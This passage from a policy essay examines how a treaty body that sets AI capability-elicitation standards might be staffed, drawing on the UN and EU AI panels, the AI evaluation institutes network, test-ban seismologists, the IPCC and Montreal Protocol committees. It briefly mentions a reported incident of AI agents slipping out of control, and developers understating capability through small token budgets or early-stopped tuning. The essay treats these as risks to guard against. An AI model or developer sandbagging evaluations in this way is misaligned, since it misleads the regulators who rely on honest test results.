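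Still, the panel's speed is only moderate evidence for the third premise. The panel summarises existing research, which is easier than writing a rule that decides whether a company may keep its product. Oweke also points out that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. A yearly cycle would be too slow for elicitation standards, because the cyber time horizon of the best models grows almost sixfold in a year at the pace UK AISI estimated. With the half-yearly cycle that the Oxford group proposed, it would grow just under two and a half times between revisions.

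The brief also depended on other people's access to evidence. It cites METR's August report on the incident, and METR had seen only what OpenAI let it see. Members who are free from instructions still can't follow evidence that a company doesn't share.

### Has the panel shown that it is independent?

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel had asserted its independence without demonstrating it. They found that the panel had not explained how it stays independent of industry or of states. The panel named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions, and it published no declarations of interest for individual members. It also didn't explain how it settled disagreements,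 reporting a broad consensus and saying only that no member endorses every point.

Tucker and colleagues also criticize the report for relying heavily on figures from developers and people close to them, even though it warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. The report also gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk more space than the everyday harms of existing systems, an emphasis that matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. Tucker and colleagues don't doubt those members' integrity and state that none of this is evidence of capture, but they object that outsiders have no way to check for it.

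The UN's FAQ relies on members' duty to disclose their interests and on their serving in a personal capacity. It adds that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. These rules protect against interference from officials, but they don't answer the complaint, because resolution 79/325 doesn't require anyone to publish what members disclose. Publication would be easy to add. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency already keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations. They also want a standing conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules, and pooled funding so that no single donor's money goes to a particular piece of work.

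One of the five, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism comes from someone who supported the idea. In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) also criticized the panel's thematic brief, in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argued that the panel described the Hugging Face incident mainly as a failure of the model's alignment, when it was a failure of corporate oversight that liability law could address. The brief may still be correct about how agents can slip out of control. But the dispute suggests that experts who take instructions from nobody can agree about what happened and still disagree about what kind of failure it was.

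On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) made the more serious allegation that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. His article is headlined *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*.

Other sources support part of this. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *The Guardian’s Funding Relationship With Liberal Group Omidyar Raises Conflict Of Interest* reports that the Omidyar Network disclosed an investment in Anthropic in April 2024. The outlet is conservative and was attacking a liberal donor, but the date and the company can be checked. If the report is right, one of the panel's four named funders has had a financial interest in a company whose models the panel discusses. The list of funders doesn't by itself establish the link to OpenAI's backers that Ahmed also alleges, and a donor's investment doesn't show that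 any member has a personal stake in Anthropic or that the money changed the panel's report. If the UN had conceded that a conflict exists, it would have admitted very little about anyone's conduct. Outsiders can't tell how much the panel depends on this donor without knowing the amounts. Such money is also hard to avoid, and Tech Policy Press, which published both of the Umeå critiques, has received a grant from the Omidyar Network as well.

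Public funding raises similar questions. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, also chaired the International AI Safety Report for the British government. Kahl (2026), a blogger, writes in *One Expert, Many Seats* that in 2025 the government gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the institute Bengio founded, and that the first reason it gave was his role as chair. Kahl accepts that each of Bengio's public roles may be properly governed, but asks who checks how they fit together. In a small field, the same few people tend to hold several such roles, and a technical body would probably want to appoint some of them.

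### The stricter European rules

The EU's scientific panel advises the officials who enforce the AI Act. Its tasks include helping to develop methods for evaluating what general-purpose models can do, so its work is closer to setting elicitation standards than the UN panel's is. It can also alert the European AI Office to systemic risks. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) sets out the terms, which follow Implementing Regulation 2025/454.

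| | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 | 60 |
| Term | three years | two years, renewable |
| Who appoints | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | European Commission |
| Nationality | at most two per country | at least four-fifths from the EU and associated countries |
| Staff of AI companies | allowed, at most two per company | barred |
| Declarations of interest | required | required and published |
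| Removal | no procedure in the resolution | Commission may dismiss |

The Commission bars anyone who works for, or has a contract with, a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. The bar lasts from the day of application until the end of the term, and it would exclude all four of the UN panel members who work for American technology companies. Applicants must also declare jobs, consultancies and research support from the past five years, along with their current investments and relevant circumstances of close family members. Past employment doesn't disqualify anyone, so a researcher could apparently apply right after leaving a developer.

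The contract rule might exclude too many people if it were copied into a treaty. People who test unreleased models usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement with the developer, which is a contract. Read strictly, the rule would disqualify the most experienced independent testers but admit a professor who has never worked with a model before its release. A treaty could avoid this by exempting contracts that only grant access and carry no payment.

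The nationality rule has a similar drawback. It reserves at least four-fifths of the 60 seats, or 48, for experts from the EU and its three associated countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which leaves at most 12 for everyone else. British and American experts would compete with the rest of the world for those 12, although UK AISI, CAISI and METR are all in Britain or the United States. The rule makes sense for a body that serves EU regulators, but it would serve no purpose in a worldwide treaty.

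The European panel is better protected from companies than the UN panel, but it is less independent of its sponsor. Commission staff provide the secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and chooses members for particular tasks in consultation with the chair. The panel can't adopt its own rules of procedure unless the secretariat agrees.

Even these rules would not satisfy the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group. It sent the Commission a letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a year before the call, so the letter is a warning and has no findings about the people appointed. ICCL argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly, and that the Commission therefore cannot manage conflicts of interest and has to eliminate them. It adds that companies could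 overturn decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, as happened in a pharmaceuticals case in March 2024.

ICCL expects the Commission to find enough impartial experts easily, because the EU and its member states fund the best academics in their fields. That may be true for sixty specialists in law, ethics and computer science, but it is doubtful for elicitation, where people without ties to developers have mostly learned by working with released models. Public funding also ties experts to the governments that provide it. ICCL's fallback is more useful here. If the Commission could not find enough experts without conflicts of interest, it could hear the others in a separate advisory forum and keep them off the panel. A body setting elicitation standards could likewise question a developer's engineers without giving them a vote.

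### An older board inside a treaty

Experts serve in a personal capacity under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with inspections. The convention provides for a Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty. The Director-General appoints the board's 25 members for their expertise, in consultation with member states. The board advises, but the states keep the power to change the treaty's schedules, which list the chemicals that countries must declare and open to inspection.

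The case of Novichok nerve agents shows a limit of this arrangement. A former Soviet scientist had described them publicly, but before the treaty's 2013 review conference the board said it had too little information to comment on their existence or properties. At least one government presumably knew more. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok agent in the English city of Salisbury, and in November 2019 the member states agreed to add such agents to the schedules.

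The board's caution was scientifically sound, given the information it had. A technical body could be in the same position if intelligence services withheld what they know about attackers' methods. The twenty months between the attack and the decision also show the drawback of leaving every change to states. At the rate UK AISI reports, the cyber time horizon of the best models would double more than four times in that period.

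### Salaries, selection and mistakes

Serving in a personal capacity does not change who pays a member's salary. An engineer on leave from a developer may have no instructions and still know which findings would please her manager. Oweke notes that critics have accused some big technology companies of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. The simplest remedy is to exclude current employees, as the EU does. A more complete one is to pay members enough to leave their other jobs for the length of a term. The EU pays its experts only for specific tasks, which suits advisers with secure university posts. Fifteen full-time salaries would be a trivial expense for a treaty organisation, even at close to industry rates. But members who stop testing models will soon be out of date, so they would have to keep running evaluations as part of the job.

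Critics also say that selection is political, and the votes on the UN panel support this claim. Supporters of personal capacity can accept this and reply that a government can influence an appointment only once every several years, while a government with a delegate can intervene before every meeting. This reply is weaker if members want a second term. An EU expert who hopes to be renewed after two years has some reason to keep the Commission happy, and a single, longer term would remove that reason. Governments can also put pressure on the whole body. Under resolution 79/325, the General Assembly may decide in 2027 whether the UN panel continues, before the members' terms end in February 2029.

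The United States is home to most of the leading frontier developers. If it refused to recognise a technical body, that body would have trouble getting access to their models, even if it had majority support and had chosen its members fairly.

The hardest objection is that nobody can recall an expert for being wrong, whereas a government can quickly replace a delegate. Resolution 79/325 provides no way to remove a panel member. The European Commission may dismiss experts who lose their independence, breach professional secrecy or can no longer contribute effectively. Poor judgement is not on that list, although "contribute effectively" is vague enough to cover it. Leaving it off makes sense because anyone who could dismiss an expert for a wrong finding could also dismiss one for an unwelcome finding. When a standard is new, it may take a year or more to tell whether a finding is wrong or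 merely unwelcome.

Supporters would do better to make errors easy to correct than experts easy to remove. A technical body could publish its reasons and any dissent, and give every token budget an expiry date, so that a bad budget would lapse unless a majority defended it again. These measures work well enough when a standard is too strict, because the affected company will complain immediately. But a company has no reason to complain about a standard that is too lax, and the first sign of the error may be an attack using a model that had passed its test.

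## The case for state delegates

A state delegate speaks for a government, which can instruct her. If the technical body raises the token cap, a model that was lawful may become banned without any amendment to the treaty. The developer's home government then has to order one of its own companies to withdraw a product. Few governments would sign a treaty that let outsiders put them in that position without giving them a say.

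### Consent, and what else delegates bring

Older treaties suggest that states insist on this. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention kept control of its schedules. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, leaves even more to governments. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna explain in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that its member states must judge possible violations themselves, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on its secretariat. NORSAR, the Norwegian institute where all three worked, assesses suspected tests for its government and includes details that the treaty's secretariat has no mandate to provide.

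The need for states' consent is a better argument for letting them vote on a finished standard than for letting them write it. Under the chemical weapons treaty, advisers serve as individuals and states decide. So supporters of state delegates also have to show that governments would contribute something useful to the drafting.

A state delegate can promise that her country's AI institute will run the tests, lend staff or pay for computing, which a professor serving in a personal capacity can't do. A delegate with a security clearance can also bring her government's classified findings about attackers, though her colleagues may be unable to check them. The test-ban treaty partly addresses this problem by giving every member data from the shared monitoring stations, which each can supplement with its own intelligence.

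A government can also replace a delegate who performs badly. Saudi Arabia seems to have done this at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where its longtime chief delegate, Mohammad Al Sabban, had a reputation for obstruction. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, cites leaked American cables which suggest that some in his own government thought he no longer understood the changing mood of the climate talks. A younger team later took over, which Hughes reads as an effort to regain influence. Governments probably remove delegates for serving the national position badly rather than for being wrong about the science.

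The last claim is that states ignore standards they did not help to write. Oweke recalls that the developing countries he represented wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the UN's AI panel and a larger one in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. He argues that governments accept an institution as legitimate when they think it responds to their priorities. That is plausible, but the evidence from the older bodies described below is mixed.

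### The network of government institutes

The closest thing to a technical body of delegates is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which has several leading developers, is not a member.

Governments founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They dropped "safety" from the name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain also became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's changing priorities and the need for measurement to keep up with the technology.

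The network's members represent their governments, and the American member, NIST's CAISI, says so openly. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the members "government bodies" and says CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. CAISI also wants the network's practices to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

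These delegates have worked quickly. They published a list of points of agreement in February 2026, two months after the San Diego meeting, and best-practice guidance in July. That is about as fast as the UN panel produced its first report, though neither text is binding.

The guidance has useful advice on elicitation. The network recommends that evaluators split their tasks into three sets with no overlap:

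- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, for trying things out by hand and seeing how the model behaves.
- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, for adjusting prompts and other settings.
- An evaluation set, the 20–30% that stays unseen until the final run.

The percentages are a rule of thumb, since the absolute number of tasks in a set usually matters more. Evaluators should also record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. With those records, an inspector could see whether a developer had stopped tuning as soon as it had a conveniently low score. For safeguards, evaluators should record whether they left them on, why, and how they tried to get round them.

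The members also agreed that testers should always score different models' answers in the same way, but may need to vary the prompts and settings when they want to know what each model can do. A treaty with a capability trigger depends on what a model can do, so this principle supports fitting the harness to each model rather than using one plain harness for all.

But the guidance sets no minimum token budget or number of attempts, and no stopping rule. The network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. A developer could follow all the advice on elicitation with a very small budget, as long as it recorded that budget.

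### Why the guidance leaves out agents

The guidance covers automated tests, in which software grades the model's answers. It excludes tests of agents and safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, the interpretation of results, and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task compared with a tool such as an internet search. A treaty concerned with cyberattacks or biological weapons would need most of these.

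One possible explanation is that governments could agree only on the easy parts. The February list partly supports this. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that participants did not agree on how flexible report templates should be. They also left open what evaluators should share about dangerous capabilities and how best to test whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them. By July, individual members had published on some of these questions under their own names. Singapore wrote about testing systems, Canada about what evaluators should disclose, and France about priorities when resources are short. Canada argued for maximum transparency but would withhold sensitive details, such as data on biological hazards and methods of breaking safeguards.

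The network's explanation is that its audience, new outside evaluators, will probably start with automated tests. For agents, it refers readers to guides by METR and others, and it says much of its advice applies to agents as well. Its members had already worked together on agents in a joint exercise, led by Britain, Singapore and Japan, that tested them for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Agents are also next on the agenda, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

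For agents, the stated audience is the better explanation. If governments had found the subject too divisive, they would be unlikely to have run a joint exercise on it and then scheduled guidance. The explanation is less clear for safeguards and human uplift, because the network says only that it may return to them. Canada would keep private details such as methods of breaking safeguards, which would be hard to put in a public document even if all ten governments agreed on them.

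The guidance is a poor test of whether delegates can agree on a binding standard, because no company loses a product as a result of it and most of the members are allies. If the next document sets a minimum token budget for agents, the members will have agreed on something closer to what a treaty would require.

### Seismologists sent by governments

A more demanding precedent comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether anyone could verify a ban on nuclear tests. Sweden proposed a technical group to study the question, according to *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) by VERTIC, a nonprofit that works on treaty verification. The Group of Scientific Experts met in Geneva from 1976 to 1996, under what became the Conference on Disarmament, to specify a worldwide system for detecting underground explosions.

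Most of the experts were seismologists, and they came as members of national delegations. A progress report to the Conference on Disarmament from around the time of the group's second global test lists participants from the Soviet Union, the United States, Iran and Pakistan, among others. Seven states outside the conference also sent participants.

The group also tested its ideas in worldwide trials of data exchange in 1984 and 1991, and began a third trial in 1995. Diplomats didn't start negotiating the treaty until 1994, ten years after the first trial. Ringdal and colleagues write that the negotiators drew heavily on the group's results and on the expertise of its delegations. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The monitoring network that grew out of this work has detected all six North Korean nuclear tests.

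VERTIC credits the group's success partly to its distance from diplomacy. The group had a political mandate, but its research did not depend on the state of negotiations. According to Ola Dahlman, who chaired the group, the official link still mattered because it let governments commit experts to the meetings and invest heavily in monitoring stations and trials. Dahlman and Ringdal, the group's scientific secretary for all twenty years, both had reason to think well of it, but the trials and the working network are documented.

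Governments could convene an elicitation group before they negotiate a treaty. Its members could test the same open-weight model under several token budgets and harnesses, then compare results to learn where their methods diverge. Diplomats would then have a tested procedure to adopt when they met.

The group's pace would be harder to copy, because the cyber time horizon of the best models doubles every few months, while seismic waves behave the same way from one meeting to the next. Seismologists could also record a Soviet explosion from Norway without Soviet permission, whereas testers of a closed model need access to it. And for most of the group's existence no treaty was close, which probably made it easier for governments to leave the scientists alone.

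The aftermath also weakens the claim that states accept what they help to write. Pakistan took part in the group, but it had not signed the treaty when it tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and it still had not signed when Ringdal and colleagues finished their book in 2021. The treaty had not entered into force by then either, because that requires ratification by 44 named countries. The seismologists are not to blame for this, since states decide on security grounds whether to give up nuclear tests. States would probably decide whether to give up a powerful AI model in much the same way.

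### What governments changed in the climate summaries

The IPCC is an example of a body whose delegates go through a scientific text themselves. Scientists write its long reports and draft a summary for policymakers, and governments must then approve the summary by consensus, sentence by sentence. During the session, the scientists judge whether each proposed change to the summary is consistent with the full report. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without line-by-line discussion, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024).

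In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared drafts and final versions of eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. In one summary, they classified all 886 changes. The scientists drafting that summary made 598 of these before the approval session, in response to written comments from governments, mostly for clarity, rigour or explanation. The other 288 came during the session and more often concerned policy relevance, extra examples and emphasis. Mach and colleagues chose the summary they knew best and judged the purpose of each change themselves, so this breakdown is less certain than the word counts.

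They also measured some politically sensitive passages in the fifth assessment:

| Passage | Words in the draft sent to governments | Words in the final summary |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | 132 | 217 |
| Cumulative emissions and climate targets | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 |
| International cooperation on cutting emissions | 677 | 233 |
| Box on the aim of the UN climate convention (synthesis report) | 156 | 0 |

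China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil strongly opposed the passage on cumulative emissions, according to *Changing climate change*, and it was reportedly the last part of that summary to be approved. The scientists had expected the opposition from the review comments and had prepared the underlying chapter for it. The final passage was almost twice as long as the draft, which may have made it more careful or only harder to read.

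Some figures sorted countries' emissions by region or income, and some governments feared that these new categories would weaken the distinction between developed and developing countries in the next climate agreement. Hughes describes a three-day attempt at a compromise, after which the session deleted the figures and the accompanying paragraphs.

More recent sessions have followed a similar pattern. Stars and Stripes (2023), citing an account by the only news organisation allowed to observe, reported that China, the United States, Saudi Arabia and Norway were among the countries that significantly altered the 2023 summary. Governments seem to leave most of the science unchanged and fight over findings that affect what they will have to do. Nearly every line of an elicitation standard would affect what they have to do.

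Supporters of approval reply that it gives governments a stake in the result. Mach and colleagues believe that it builds shared ownership, but they studied the texts rather than what governments did afterwards. That ownership may not extend far beyond the delegates. Members of the British parliament underestimate how urgently global emissions need to peak, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*, although Britain has long been one of the more active governments at the IPCC. For an elicitation standard, acceptance by the regulators who enforce it would matter more.

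### Instructions and vetoes

The obvious objection to delegates is that a ministry can tell them what to find. During the IPCC's fourth assessment, for example, China and Saudi Arabia proposed weakening the statement that human emissions had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming. One suggestion was to remove the word "very". A delegate on a technical body could try to change "the model can complete the attack" to "the model can sometimes complete the attack", regardless of the test results.

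Instructions vary a lot in practice, though. Hughes notes that governments may not give detailed instructions to very experienced delegates, who are then free to look for solutions. David Warrilow represented Britain at the IPCC from 1995 to 2016. Other participants valued his knowledge of the science and often asked him to chair small groups that settled disputed wording. A treaty could encourage this by requiring governments to send people with testing experience for several years at a time, but it couldn't stop a ministry from calling them with instructions before an important meeting.

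Vetoes would do more damage to an elicitation standard than to a climate summary. When governments delete a figure from a summary, the evidence stays in the full report. If delegates can't agree on a minimum token budget and leave it out, testers can choose their own, and a developer close to the trigger will choose a small one. A treaty could avoid this by letting a majority decide, but a state that expects to be outvoted on its own companies' models may refuse to join.

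The IPCC's other safeguard is that scientists can reject wording that contradicts their report. A technical body would have something similar only if testers published their results before the delegates met. Delegates could then argue about which budget the treaty should require, but they would have to do so with published results showing what the model did at each one.

### States with nobody to send

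Most governments have no one who could judge such a table. The network's ten members cover 35 of the 193 countries in the United Nations, counting the whole European Union, and of those 35 only Britain and the United States are known to have much practice with unreleased models. If every party to the treaty had a delegate, most delegates would have to rely on other people's advice when they voted.

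The IPCC has had this problem for decades. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one of the approval sessions Hughes examined, 104 sent a single delegate. A country needs at least two to follow the small groups that meet in parallel and to last through the all-night sessions at the end. About 30 countries do most of the work. In the sixth assessment, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions. The 2023 session ran 49 hours over, which raised concerns about a "lack of inclusivity", although IISD also reports that no single delegation dominated.

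Small states have partly solved this by pooling their efforts. Island states that agree on climate change spread their delegates across parallel meetings and support one another's proposals. Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago together made 6% of the interventions in the sixth assessment, two-thirds as many as the United States. A regional group could similarly share one delegate and a small staff of testers on a technical body. Pooling works best when members want the same thing, as island states do about sea levels. Countries with no AI developers may have less in common, since some will want protection from dangerous models and others will want cheap access to them.

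Training is slower but more lasting. Norway became a leader in detecting nuclear tests partly because the United States paid for a large array of seismometers there, which began full operation around 1970. In 1985 NORSAR, which ran the array, hosted a workshop for the whole disarmament conference, with 84 participants from 41 countries, and it has since helped train specialists in Central Asia. The people VERTIC consulted about a new expert group on nuclear disarmament also wanted training to be an important part of the group's work.

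Elicitation should take less than fifteen years to learn, because a trainee can practise on open-weight models without waiting for anyone to build an array. A treaty organisation could pay for computing and send trainees to the British or American institutes, if those governments agreed. Besides new skills, trainees might bring home their hosts' assumptions about how much testing is enough.

A government can also borrow experts from outside organisations. Saint Kitts and Nevis sent four people to approve the IPCC's latest synthesis report, and three of them came from Climate Analytics, a research organisation. A state without testers could likewise fill its seat on the technical body with someone from a nonprofit evaluator. It could also accept free help from a developer, so the rules on conflicts of interest would have to cover delegates as well as independent experts.

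## The case for industry seats

An industry seat is reserved for a representative of a company or trade association, so its holder would help write the rules that determine whether the company's own product is legal. Even without such a seat, a developer that helped a government fill its seat would influence the standard through that government's vote, and supporters of industry seats would rather let companies in openly.

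### What companies would bring

The first argument for industry seats is that developers have more expertise. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is about who should build tests of AI models rather than who should set a treaty's standard, but much of its reasoning applies to both. Thurnherr and colleagues think companies can build good tests at low cost where the work needs a lot of expertise and access. Elicitation often has to be adapted to each model by trial and error, so the people who devise the method may need almost as much access as the people who run the test, and developers' engineers already have that access.

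Companies can also say what a test costs. UK AISI found that runs under its 50-million-token cap cost about $10 on average. At that rate, a test of 100 tasks with ten attempts at each would cost around $10,000 in computing, which is trivial for a frontier developer. Engineers' time, further training and any delay to a release probably cost more. Outsiders can only guess at those costs, but companies have a reason to exaggerate them.

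Supporters also expect companies to comply more readily with rules they helped write. A company would find it awkward to call a procedure unworkable after its own representative had accepted it. Goodwill would matter most for things inspectors can't easily check, such as how hard a developer's staff tuned their prompts before recording a low score.

Finally, companies without seats will still try to influence the body through friendly ministries, research grants and private briefings. A seat would put some of that influence on the record, though a company with one could still use these other channels.

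Thurnherr and colleagues suggest checking advice from people with a conflict of interest by asking whether a public body could tell if the advice was bad, and how soon. If a company says that ten million tokens are enough for a cyber test, a government institute with access to the model can try fifty million and see whether the score rises. If the company says that further training would draw out no more capability, the institute might need months to find out. The memo would leave the most sensitive tests, such as whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, to government bodies.

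### Voting, listening and giving evidence

A company could be present on the body in at least four ways, and an argument for one does not always support the others.

| Form of presence | Votes | Joins the discussion | Sees drafts early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting seat | yes | yes | yes |
| Non-voting seat | no | yes | yes |
| Observer | no | usually only if invited | often |
| Witness | no | presents evidence and answers questions | only what the body chooses to show |

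The body can get industry's technical knowledge from witnesses. An engineer doesn't need a seat to explain why a plain harness understates what her company's model can do. The stronger argument for seats is that companies are more likely to comply with rules they helped write, since people rarely feel they wrote a rule just because they were questioned about it. A non-voting seat might be enough, especially on a body that works by consensus, where a persuasive member without a vote can have more influence than a silent member with one.

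Observers can do harm. A company that hears the body leaning towards a larger token budget gets weeks or months to lobby its government before the decision, without contributing anything in return.

In all four forms, the person speaks for the company. A treaty could instead appoint company employees as individuals, and the best precedent for industry involvement does this.

### Engineers in the ozone treaty

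The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. When governments began to consider cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, one American study estimated that the country could cut its use by at most 25% at any price, and another put the limit at 50%. Advocates of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to rebut industry's claims, according to *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* in Issues in Science and Technology, which credits the treaty's expert panels with ending the deadlock. The treaty eventually eliminated about 95% of CFCs, according to Gareau's *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (2010).

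The panel on technology is now the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. It has 18 to 22 members and works through committees of about 20 people, each covering a group of uses such as refrigeration or fire suppression. Many of the people who knew how to replace CFCs worked for companies that made or used them. Gareau notes that industry supplied most members of the expert panels on CFCs.

None of them holds an industry seat in the strict sense. The current rules, set out in the UN Environment Programme's *Decision XXIV/8*, require members to serve "on a personal basis as experts" and to take no instructions from governments, industries or campaign groups, whoever nominated them. Observers may not attend meetings. Anyone may submit information with prior notice, and the experts can hear that person if they think it necessary. The treaty therefore admits industry's knowledge through individual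 members and witnesses, but provides no seats for company representatives.

The committees work by consensus, and their reports must include minority views. The panel can comment on a committee's report but must forward it to the member states unchanged, apart from agreed corrections. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023), a favorable account of the treaty, gives much of the credit to advice that reached governments "unedited and uncensored for political convenience". Harvard's Belfer Center has recommended the panel as a model for carrying out the Paris climate agreement.

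But the panel has less power than the technical body would have. It doesn't recommend policy, and the member states decide what to ban or exempt. An engineer whose committee could get a model banned would be under much more pressure from her employer than one who helps draft advice.

### How the halon committee turned down every request

Halons are gases that put out fires without ruining electronics or leaving a residue. In 1992 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed that developed countries would stop producing them by the start of 1994, except for essential uses. A use qualified only if it was necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, it had no feasible alternative, and existing stocks could not meet the need.

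The Halons Technical Options Committee reviewed the requests in 1993 and unanimously found that none of them justified new production (UNEP, *Executive Summary of The 1993 Report of the Halons Technical Options Committee*, 1993). Applicants had asked for less than 200 tonnes of halon 1301, the main gas used in fixed systems. The committee estimated that equipment due for retirement in 1994 would release about 5,400 tonnes for recycling, so the requests came to 3.7% of what would be available anyway. Applicants also wanted about 85 tonnes of halon 1211, of which some 1,200 tonnes would be available.

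The committee also worried that exemptions would slow down recycling and the search for replacements. Some of the heaviest users seem to have accepted this argument before the committee ruled. The armed forces of Russia, Sweden, Britain and the United States did not apply for exemptions, nor did NASA or any aircraft manufacturer.

The committee's membership helps explain why the finding carried weight. One report by the Halons Technical Options Committee lists members from British Airways, the World Bank and the US Environmental Protection Agency, and separately lists staff of the chemical company DuPont and the fire-protection firm Kidde-Fenwal as consulting experts. An airline engineer who says that aviation can rely on recycled halon is hard to dismiss as an outsider.

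This was a fairly easy case. The stocks were large, and every producer in the developed countries had closed its plants or planned to by the end of 1993, so probably few members had an employer with much to lose. Still, the case suggests that industry seats on an elicitation body needn't go to developers. They could go to security engineers from power companies and banks, which would be targets of the attacks a cyber trigger is meant to catch. These engineers know what a serious attacker does, and although they would have an interest too, it would mostly be in strict tests.

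### Why methyl bromide went differently

Growers treated soil with the pesticide methyl bromide, especially for strawberries and tomatoes. The treaty set up a committee on it much like the others, but this one had 65 members, including the chemical's producers. Gareau quotes the policy scholar Edward Parson, who writes that these producers had no plans to sell alternatives and that they and many users fought to have the first report conclude that none existed. Members accused one another of bad faith, and producers and users attacked the report when it came out.

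The people running the process told Parson that they had kept CFC producers out in 1989 because they expected this kind of obstruction. It never happened once they let the producers in. Jonathan Banks, then co-chair of the methyl bromide committee, said the difference was that the methyl bromide industry produced no alternatives and so had no business interest in them. The largest CFC makers, by contrast, expected to sell the substitutes.

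The committee's findings nevertheless became steadily less favourable to the producers, as Gareau's account shows:

| Year | What the committee reported | What the member states did |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | no viable alternative for less than 10% of 1991 use | agreed exemptions for quarantine and pre-shipment uses |
| 1995 | most members thought a 50% cut feasible by 2001; minorities favoured a complete phase-out or a cut of a few percent | set a gradual phase-out |
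| 1997 | a 75% cut was possible | moved the end date for developed countries to 2005 |
| 1998 | alternatives existed for 95% of uses | |
| 2003 | alternatives were viable for all strawberry and tomato production | allowed almost 10,000 tonnes for American strawberries and tomatoes in 2005 |

So the producers on the committee didn't stop it from reaching conclusions they disliked. The later delay came mainly from the exemption rule. For CFCs, an exempt use had to be critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, the government requesting the exemption only had to find that growers would otherwise suffer a "significant market disruption". The American case rested on work by agricultural economists and scientists at the University of California, Davis, with funding from the California Strawberry Commission. The United States had almost half the world's exemptions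 in 2005 and more than 90% in 2009.

This partly supports the claim about unseen influence. Growers got much more from their government than producers had from arguing inside the committee. But having producers on the committee didn't prevent outside lobbying, and it damaged the committee's authority. Gareau reports that both sides of the dispute used the committee's apparent bias as a political weapon for years, which made a correct finding easier to ignore.

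A developer could be in either position. If the treaty let it sell a version of the model without the dangerous capability, it would have something like a CFC maker's substitute, and its engineers could be more candid about the original. If removing the capability would spoil the product, or if the company's value depends on each model being stronger than the last, the developer is closer to a methyl bromide producer. Developers of general-purpose models that are good at hacking because they are good at programming are probably in this second position.

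### New rules on nomination and disclosure

The panel's first remedy was to change the membership. According to Gareau, it recommended a smaller methyl bromide committee and wanted experts assessed on whether they represented companies that sold alternatives. By June 2004 the committee had 39 members, according to UNEP's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004). The affiliations listed there include government researchers, regulators, academics and fumigators, but no manufacturers. Eleven members had served ten years or more.

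Members already declared their interests at that point, but the forms stayed with the committee's co-chairs. Anyone with a financial or professional interest in an exemption request had to withdraw from all discussion of it. Experts from developed countries also had to find their own funding, normally from the governments, organisations or companies they worked for. A technical body that copied this funding rule would favour people whose employers were willing to pay, as frontier developers would be.

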